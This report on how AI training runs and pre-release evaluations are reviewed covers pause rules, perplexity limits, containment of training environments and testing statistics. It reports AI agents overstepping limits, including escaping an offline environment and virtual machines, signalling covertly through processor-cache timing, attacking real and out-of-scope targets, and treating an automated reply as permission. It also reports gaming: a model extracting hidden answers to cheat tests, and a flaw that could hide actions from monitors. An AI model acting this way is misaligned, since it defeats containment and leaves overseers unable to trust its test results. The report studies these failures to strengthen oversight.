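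卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority monitoring alert in time. In August, OpenAI's system still relied on people to decide whether to pause. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alert was false or pause the activity. A model could therefore keep going for up to an hour, which is a long time for an agent breaking into a network. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

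The guidelines also set out how the company should reach a decision. Once the training team has finished its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify its claims. The company also needs a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on the case if someone finds a flaw that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole.

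After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing parts of the training and seeing whether the behaviour returns. The company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

This is a good design in many ways. The dissent report gives someone the job of arguing against the run, and the individual vetoes let a worried leader stop it without winning a majority. But everyone with a veto works for the company, so a run that is good for the company and bad for everyone else might still go ahead. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that even the full version would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice.

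### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would slow progress at the frontier. It would also set a speed limit on AI's role in its own development to rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

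The first principle would require companies to assess risks earlier, each time they start training a new frontier model and each time they deploy one internally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The assessment for internal deployment would come before the model could help design its successor, whereas one shortly before public release might come after months of such work.

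Anthropic is trying a small version of the speed limit on itself. After it trains any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at improving future models. Testers could use that time to find a dangerous tendency before the model influences the next generation. But the wait would slow development only slightly. If a company produced such a model every four months, the wait would take up a little over a tenth of the cycle, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

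Anthropic's larger step was to delay the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Constantin adds that it had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

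Security and alignment are both sensible reasons to wait at this stage. Theft becomes a risk as soon as the weights are worth stealing, and changing the training before a run is easier than correcting a finished model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which seems fair. But Anthropic set the condition and will also decide whether it has met it. An outside reviewer would want to know in advance which security and alignment results would let pretraining begin in January and which would postpone it again.

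### Limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on training limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let p₁ be the probability it gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on up to pₙ. The average loss, L, is:

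L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity = e^L

L is also called log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model assigned them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The logarithms add up to about −3.22, so L is about 0.80 and the perplexity is about 2.24. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

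OpenAI's figures come from a held-out portion of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small differences in score can accompany very large differences in ability.

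Perplexity has some advantages over compute as a trigger for review. A developer can measure it throughout pretraining, and the score improves when better methods get more out of the same number of operations, which a compute threshold would miss. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made much the same point.

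Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, two companies' models might predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company's system divides the text into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200, the average loss per token is 0.8 for the first model and 1.0 for the second, so the second looks much worse although it is equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead would remove this difference. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested a measure of this kind, bits per byte.

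The choice of test text also affects the score. A model trained on a lot of computer code will do well on a test made of code, whatever its other abilities. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test set and the same method of dividing text. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But few rivals will have access to OpenAI's private code, and Infocom points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own scores either.

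Perplexity also misses gains from longer reasoning. It measures how well the base model predicts a fixed text, not what the model can work out by writing thousands of tokens before answering. A model might solve 20% of a set of problems when it answers at once and 70% when it reasons at length, with the same base-model perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although reasoning models arrived in between and greatly increased what the models could do. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also give a developer a reason to stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend more on reinforcement learning.

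Some of any text is impossible to predict, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose it were 0.60 on OpenAI's test. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.64 would remove 60% of what was left. Evenly spaced limits on the score would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports basing shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI's example is a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out.

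To turn that into a condition for continuing a run, testers could give the model tasks where they can independently check whether it cheated. If it cheated 200 times and the monitor caught 180, the detection rate would be 90%. A reviewer would also need the false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything catches every cheat. OpenAI has not said what detection rate would be high enough. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki has not set a first perplexity limit or a date for one. The company also has not said who would enforce the limits. The proposal is a promising way to decide when to look more closely at a run, but it is far from a rule that a regulator could apply.

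### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has interrupted training at least twice since the Hugging Face breach in July. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

The September pause followed a breach during training. An internal research model exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Reports differ on the date, although they draw on the same OpenAI post. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, and IT之家's *OpenAI 为前沿 AI 训练 / 评估开启“断网闭关”模式，遏制其越狱攻击* gives 20 September. The later date is more likely because OpenAI announced the pause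 in late September.

According to OpenAI's post of 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company now trains frontier models without access to the live internet. Training takes place in an "offline world" of stored web pages, where the models can still use browsers and run code. OpenAI also limited communication between agents and improved the systems that detect unusual behaviour and stop a run.

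The company then had its own agents try to break out. After the July breach, it had kept some network connections for services such as logging and checking users' identities, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to isolate a program from the real one. In another test, agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated by changing data in a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and timing how long the data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. A reviewer who only read the containment plan would probably not have found this way of communicating.

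OpenAI says it fixed the flaws it found and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. The public could not examine its reasons for restarting until it published its account 22 days later. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

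The pause led to real repairs, though OpenAI says it also put the company at a significant competitive disadvantage. The rule for ending the restriction is vague. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not say what those improvements would look like.

### Where training reviews can fail

Even a good filing and a reviewer with real power would leave serious problems. One is that nobody can reliably forecast what a model will be able to do. Developers can often predict a model's loss from its size and data, but not which abilities it will have at that loss. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which scores. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says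 that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Belfield also expects surprises during training and wants developers to explain how they will watch for them. A reviewer who approves a run based on a forecast should therefore keep the power to stop the run later.

It is also unclear when training starts. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because internal tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. thezvi reports that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement-learning runs. Those runs could produce several new models without new pretraining, so a rule that applied only at the start of pretraining would not cover any of them. OpenAI acknowledges that new methods can make training phases harder to tell apart. Requiring a review before a developer continues a run, as well as before it starts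 one, helps cover such cases. Someone still has to decide how much a plan can change before the developer must file again.

Secrecy limits who can check any of this. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually guard pretraining measurements as trade secrets, and OpenAI said its own disclosure gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Securities law may be another obstacle. Anthropic went public in November, and thezvi suggests that restrictions on what it can say after the listing may keep it from publishing comparable figures before mid-December. A confidential filing would avoid much of this problem, but the public would then have to trust a reviewer whose evidence it can't see.

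Finally, a pause rarely stops everything. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause. OpenAI said it needed them to study the models' behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before the large run went ahead. This is a good reason, because a company that stopped all experiments would learn nothing that could justify starting again. But researchers can also use small runs to learn how to train the next model more efficiently, and the large run may then produce a more capable model than originally planned. A reviewer could allow only safety experiments during a pause, but the same experiment often improves both safety and efficiency. It may be more practical to let small runs continue under a compute limit and require a new capability forecast before the large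 one resumes.

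## Running an evaluation before release

Once a model exists, reviewers no longer have to forecast what it will be able to do, because testers can give it tasks and watch. But testers can't let the harm they are worried about happen, such as someone releasing a virus with the model's help. Instead, they choose a safe task that resembles the harmful one, measure how well the model does, and argue from that result to the real case. Most of the effort in a good evaluation goes into supporting that argument.

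### Describing the harm

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, what access they would have and which steps they would have to complete. They then need a specific question, such as "Can someone without laboratory training use the model to learn the steps of making a virus?", to decide whom to recruit, what to ask of them and what to compare the results with. "Can the model help with biological weapons?" is too vague to test. A trained virologist would need different help, so testing beginners reveals little about the danger from experts.

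The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* advises testers to design tests around a particular kind of attacker, such as someone who misuses the public interface or a thief who has the model's weights but little computing power to retrain them. An attacker with unlimited resources could probably do the damage without AI, so testing against one would reveal little about what the model adds.

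The model itself may also cause harm. When OpenAI worked out which safeguards Astra needed, it planned separately for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model. A capability evaluation covers most of what testers need to know about malicious users, but they also need a propensity evaluation for unauthorised actions.

### Choosing tasks that stand for the hard steps

Many steps of an attack are easy with or without AI. Testers therefore ask experts which steps usually stop people, and build tasks around those. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a bottleneck assessment. If beginners fail because they lack laboratory skills that the model can't teach, its excellent knowledge of biology matters less. The experts may be wrong, since a model might offer a way round a step that everyone thought unavoidable. A threat simulation, in which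 people or models attempt a long stretch of the attack, relies less on the experts' judgement but usually costs more.

Hacking is easier to simulate than most threats because testers can build a fake network and let a model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses both short tasks and full simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 short tasks at four difficulty levels, covering skills such as cryptography and website attacks.

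A real attack is a chain of such tasks, and a model that can do each one may still fail to complete the chain. If a model completed each of 32 steps 95% of the time and could never retry, it would finish the chain only 19% of the time. In practice a model can retry, so its success depends heavily on whether it detects that a step has failed and finds another approach, which short tasks don't measure well.

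AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a later checkpoint (a version saved after more training) finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

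The network was an easy target in some ways, because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's hardest simulation so far, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no planted way in. The company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. In results published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

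Testers also have to check why a model failed. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves attacking operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment). The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so, as AISI pointed out, its failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

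Difficulty labels need the same care. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, with challenges graded from Easy to Elite. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium ones and 17% of Hard ones. Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39% on the same levels, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. If the labels matched what models find difficult, each model's scores should have fallen from Easy to Hard. Astra's improvement over Sol is informative, but its 39% on Hard challenges means little by itself.

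### Cheap tests first

The Forum's taxonomy distinguishes three methods. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks that a computer can usually score. In red-teaming, people or sometimes automated systems act as attackers and look for weaknesses. Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who don't, to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of doing something harmful.

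A benchmark is quick to run again on every new version, while a controlled trial can take months and more than a hundred volunteers. It makes sense to start with benchmarks and run controlled trials only on models that might be dangerous. The Forum suggests comparing a new model with one that developers have already judged safe enough to release. If the new model does consistently worse on the relevant benchmarks, testers can usually stop there. If it doesn't, they test the likely bottlenecks and then perhaps simulate the whole threat.

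METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders, deliberately sets screening scores far below those of human experts. For example, experts score 79% on one test of laboratory protocols, but a developer might start the full evaluation once a model scores 50%. Some harmless models would undergo costly tests unnecessarily, but clearing a dangerous model would be a much worse mistake.

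Screening is less useful for frontier models. The Decoder reported that all current frontier models had fully solved AISI's basic hacking tasks since at least February 2026, so a perfect score on those tasks only confirms that testers need the harder ones.

### What the tester needs from the developer

METR's template sets a high standard for saying that a model can't do a task, because a determined attacker will try to get the model's best performance. The model must still fail after the kind of effort a criminal with its weights and code might make, including further training on harmful tasks, better prompts and extra tools.

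The tester needs a version without safeguards, because otherwise a refusal looks much like an inability. AISI had the safeguards switched off for both Astra models in Zero Energy. The Forum treats the safeguards as the subject of a separate evaluation, which testers run after the developer adds them. That order is sensible because testers can then tell whether a good result comes from a weak model or a strong filter, and a filter is easier to get round than a lack of ability.

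The computing budget can strongly affect an evaluation's results. In the April test, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. In a later post, AISI found that raising such limits changed both models' measured abilities and how fast the frontier seemed to advance. A limit is reasonable if it matches what an attacker would spend. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, which is unlikely to deter a criminal, so a much lower limit would have hidden a real danger.

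Time is often the scarcest resource in a pre-release evaluation. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and that OpenAI released the model in mid-November. The median run took 15.4 hours, so 12 runs in a row would have taken almost eight days. AISI could only have finished them in time by running several at once. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a single attempt of that length would fill nearly half of a four-day window. Such a schedule leaves little time to study the records, repair a faulty test and repeat it.

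A case from 2025 suggests that testers with a short deadline might dismiss flaws that attackers could use. US government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with another technique and built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

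Testers should also get the complete record of each run, including the model's reasoning traces, or chain of thought. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model succeeds by exploiting a fault in the test, its success isn't evidence of the skill being tested, and testers can only discover this by reading the record.

Testers also have obligations, above all to contain the model. In late July, AISI was comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs when some agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. Investigators identified 19 such events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The instructions had named the networks in scope. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that AISI had not designed its monitoring to follow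 the runs in real time. AISI now wants testers to justify any internet access, monitor in real time, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. A laboratory that can't do this probably shouldn't receive a model with its safeguards off.

### Finding out what the model adds

A baseline shows how much of a result is due to the model, since people who complete a dangerous task with its help might have managed it with a search engine. For hacking, AISI's baseline was partly an estimate of 20 human hours and partly the performance of earlier models. For biology, the best public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025.

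The study's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were assigned at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (the programs that detect and block dangerous requests). Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks used a harmless laboratory virus to model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

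The primary endpoint, the main result researchers choose to measure in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Without the internet-only group, someone could have reported that AI had enabled four beginners to complete the core steps of making a virus.

It would also be wrong to conclude that the models were no help. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances by three quarters or made them more than two and a half times as high. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

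Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis designed after a disappointing main result deserves less weight, but this one helps rule out very large effects.

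In December 2025, AISI had reported that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The two findings may well be compatible, because a model can help a beginner start a task and get further with it even if the beginner still fails to complete it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a written description of one.

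The trial left out some difficult parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together. Trials like this also take too long to run before every release. GPT-5 became available to participants partway through, and the models were at least six months old when the results appeared in February 2026. Such a trial is probably most valuable as a check on cheaper tests. Models were beating experts on biology benchmarks at the time, yet a high score did not mean that a beginner with the model would succeed.

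### How many runs are enough

A model's output is partly random, so a model can fail a test and then pass it on the next run. Repeated runs give a success rate, but with only a few runs, the observed rate may be very different from the true one.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so the best single estimate of its success rate is 30%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. The lower end, about 7%, is the rate at which a model would get three or more successes in ten only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, about 65%, is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation for AISI's other results gives these ranges.

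| Model and simulation | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| Later Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

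The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap a great deal. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the later version would still get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time by luck. The later version probably was better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but the change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence on its own. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to reliably distinguish a 30% success rate from a 60% one. When attempts are few, the number of steps completed can help, because it distinguishes a run that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 2.

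Small gaps on short tasks are even less informative. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. AISI's April report had given Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, so that model's score had changed by more than the gap between the two models.

For a safety decision, the result that most needs care is no success at all. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can set this equal to 5% and solve for the highest rate that the failures still allow:

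p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 failed runs this gives about 26%, so the model could still succeed one time in four. For 100 failed runs it gives about 3%. These limits are one-sided because the rate can't be below zero. For larger numbers of runs, 3 divided by n is a quick approximation. To rule out a rate above 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row. At $168 a run, that would cost about $50,000, which is affordable for a simulated network, but repeating a biology trial 299 times isn't practical.

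Whether a 3% success rate is low depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who can try 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If defenders notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out, 3% is much less alarming. A useful threat model should include the number of attempts.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the test is sound. Zero Energy had a router fault that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". Every run had the same advantage, so more runs would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

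Testers should also decide beforehand when to stop. If they test until the model succeeds and then report its success rate, they will tend to overstate it. AISI has published a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable, which saves money and makes the stopping rule explicit.

### Testing what a model tends to do

A propensity evaluation follows the same steps, but the testers don't ask for the harmful behaviour. They give the model an ordinary goal, leave it an opportunity to misbehave and count how often it does. In September 2026, AISI published such a test of GPT-6 Astra. The model had a security task with limits on what it could attack. The internet and the possible victims were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

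Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still did it occasionally. This was a good check to add because unclear instructions were the most obvious innocent explanation for the attacks.

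The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be luck if there were enough runs. For example, the percentages would fit 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 runs each, which would give confidence intervals of about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 48 runs, its true rate could still be about 6%, so it might be no safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

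Part of the gap between Astra and the two older models might come from an ambiguous message that only Astra received. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked, so they never received the reply. Running another version in which the reply is a clear "no" would help to settle this. The reasoning traces were also valuable here, because Astra's actions alone would have looked like an honest misunderstanding.

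In its own evaluations, by contrast, OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It based this partly on a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a hacking exercise with its classifiers off. OpenAI's test is probably the better guide to how often an ordinary user will have trouble, and AISI's to what could happen when a powerful model gets an aggressive task and weak supervision.

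AISI considered evaluation awareness the main limitation, since Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but did not claim to have shown that it would.

### Writing a finding that someone can use

The person who decides on a release may not be a specialist and may have only a few pages to read. "The model shows advanced cyber capabilities" would be of little help. For the April test of Mythos Preview, a usable finding might read as follows:

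A preview version of Claude Mythos, told to attack and given network access, took over a small, weakly defended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval 7% to 65%). A human would need an estimated 20 hours to do the same. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving near that limit, so a higher limit would probably raise the success rate. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one could be harder to attack, and the test does not establish whether the model could take over a well-defended network.

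This version names the model and the conditions, and shows which way each limitation probably pushes the result. That is more helpful than a list of caveats at the end, because some limitations make a model look more dangerous than it is and others make it look less so. A decision-maker reading AISI's Zero Energy results needs to know both that AISI describes them as a minimum (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*) and that the NCSC warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

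Testers should then state whether the model has reached the capability threshold, has clearly not reached it, or might have. "Might have" is often the accurate answer, though testers may be reluctant to give it. The biology trial's results, for instance, suggest that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. In METR's template, the report goes to a company committee and an outside organisation, which decide together which capabilities they can rule out. The developer must take precautions against any they can't rule out.

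### When to test again

Evaluation results apply to the version tested. The Forum recommends repeating safeguard evaluations if the developer trains the model further, changes its data or safeguards, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Further training could change both the capability and the safeguard results. A new filter doesn't change what the underlying model can do, so testers then need to repeat only the safeguard tests.

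For capabilities, METR's template requires a new evaluation of any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. It also requires one at least every six months, because better prompts and tools can improve a model without changing its weights. These triggers look too loose for 2026. The two Mythos results came about a month apart, and the later checkpoint probably didn't use four times the compute, so neither trigger would have required the test that found the improvement. A better rule might be to run the cheap tests on every new version and repeat the expensive ones whenever a score rises by more than chance would explain.

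That rule works only while the tests are hard enough that models sometimes fail. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, so the success rate could not distinguish them. The newer model, however, took little more than a third of the time and cost 61% less. AISI plans to fix the network and to test models from starting points inside and outside it. It should then rerun the older models too, or nobody will know whether a lower score comes from a weaker model or a harder test.

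## What evaluations cannot yet show

Rerunning older models on a harder test helps only if testers know what the scores mean, and they sometimes don't for the strongest models of 2026.

### When the measuring scale runs out

METR sums up a model's skill at software work as a "50% time horizon". As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is not how long a model can keep running. It is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model many tasks with known or estimated human completion times and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simple form:

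p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model completes 89% of one-hour tasks, 33% of 16-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. The estimate of h depends heavily on the longest tasks, and a test suite usually has few of them. If a model passes nearly all of the longest tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of task lengths tested, and h becomes a guess about how the model would do on longer tasks that nobody has written.

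In June 2026, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
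| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows over 3,000 pounds once a person puts their boots on. Each of the three ways of scoring the cheats has a weakness. Counting them all as failures may underrate Sol, which might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with skills it didn't show. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five working years.

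METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, but an argument from the trend would fail for a model that broke the trend, and thresholds matter most for such models.

A tester can spot this problem by scoring the same runs under several reasonable rules and checking how much the result changes. The best remedy is to publish all the results and write longer tasks. Longer tasks are expensive because a skilled person would need a full working week to measure how long a single 40-hour task takes a human.

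### A low score is only a lower bound

A capability test measures what testers managed to draw out of a model, so the model's true ability may be higher. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a post about earlier models, gives an example from Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability after giving the model one attempt per task. When the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

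A gap that large can arise without anything unusual about the model. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt at every task would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time. Which score is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. Someone who can run a program and see whether it works can keep the best of eight attempts, but the extra seven help much less when the user can't tell a working laboratory protocol from a faulty one.

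When elicitation is weak, the score is often still rising when the budget runs out, as Claude Mythos Preview's was in AISI's test, or someone else gets a much better result after release. Outsiders can rarely check for weak elicitation beforehand because companies keep most of their elicitation methods private. A developer could publish the score at several levels of effort and pay a second team to try to beat it. It could also set its capability threshold below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for ability that neither team found.

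### Models that recognise a test

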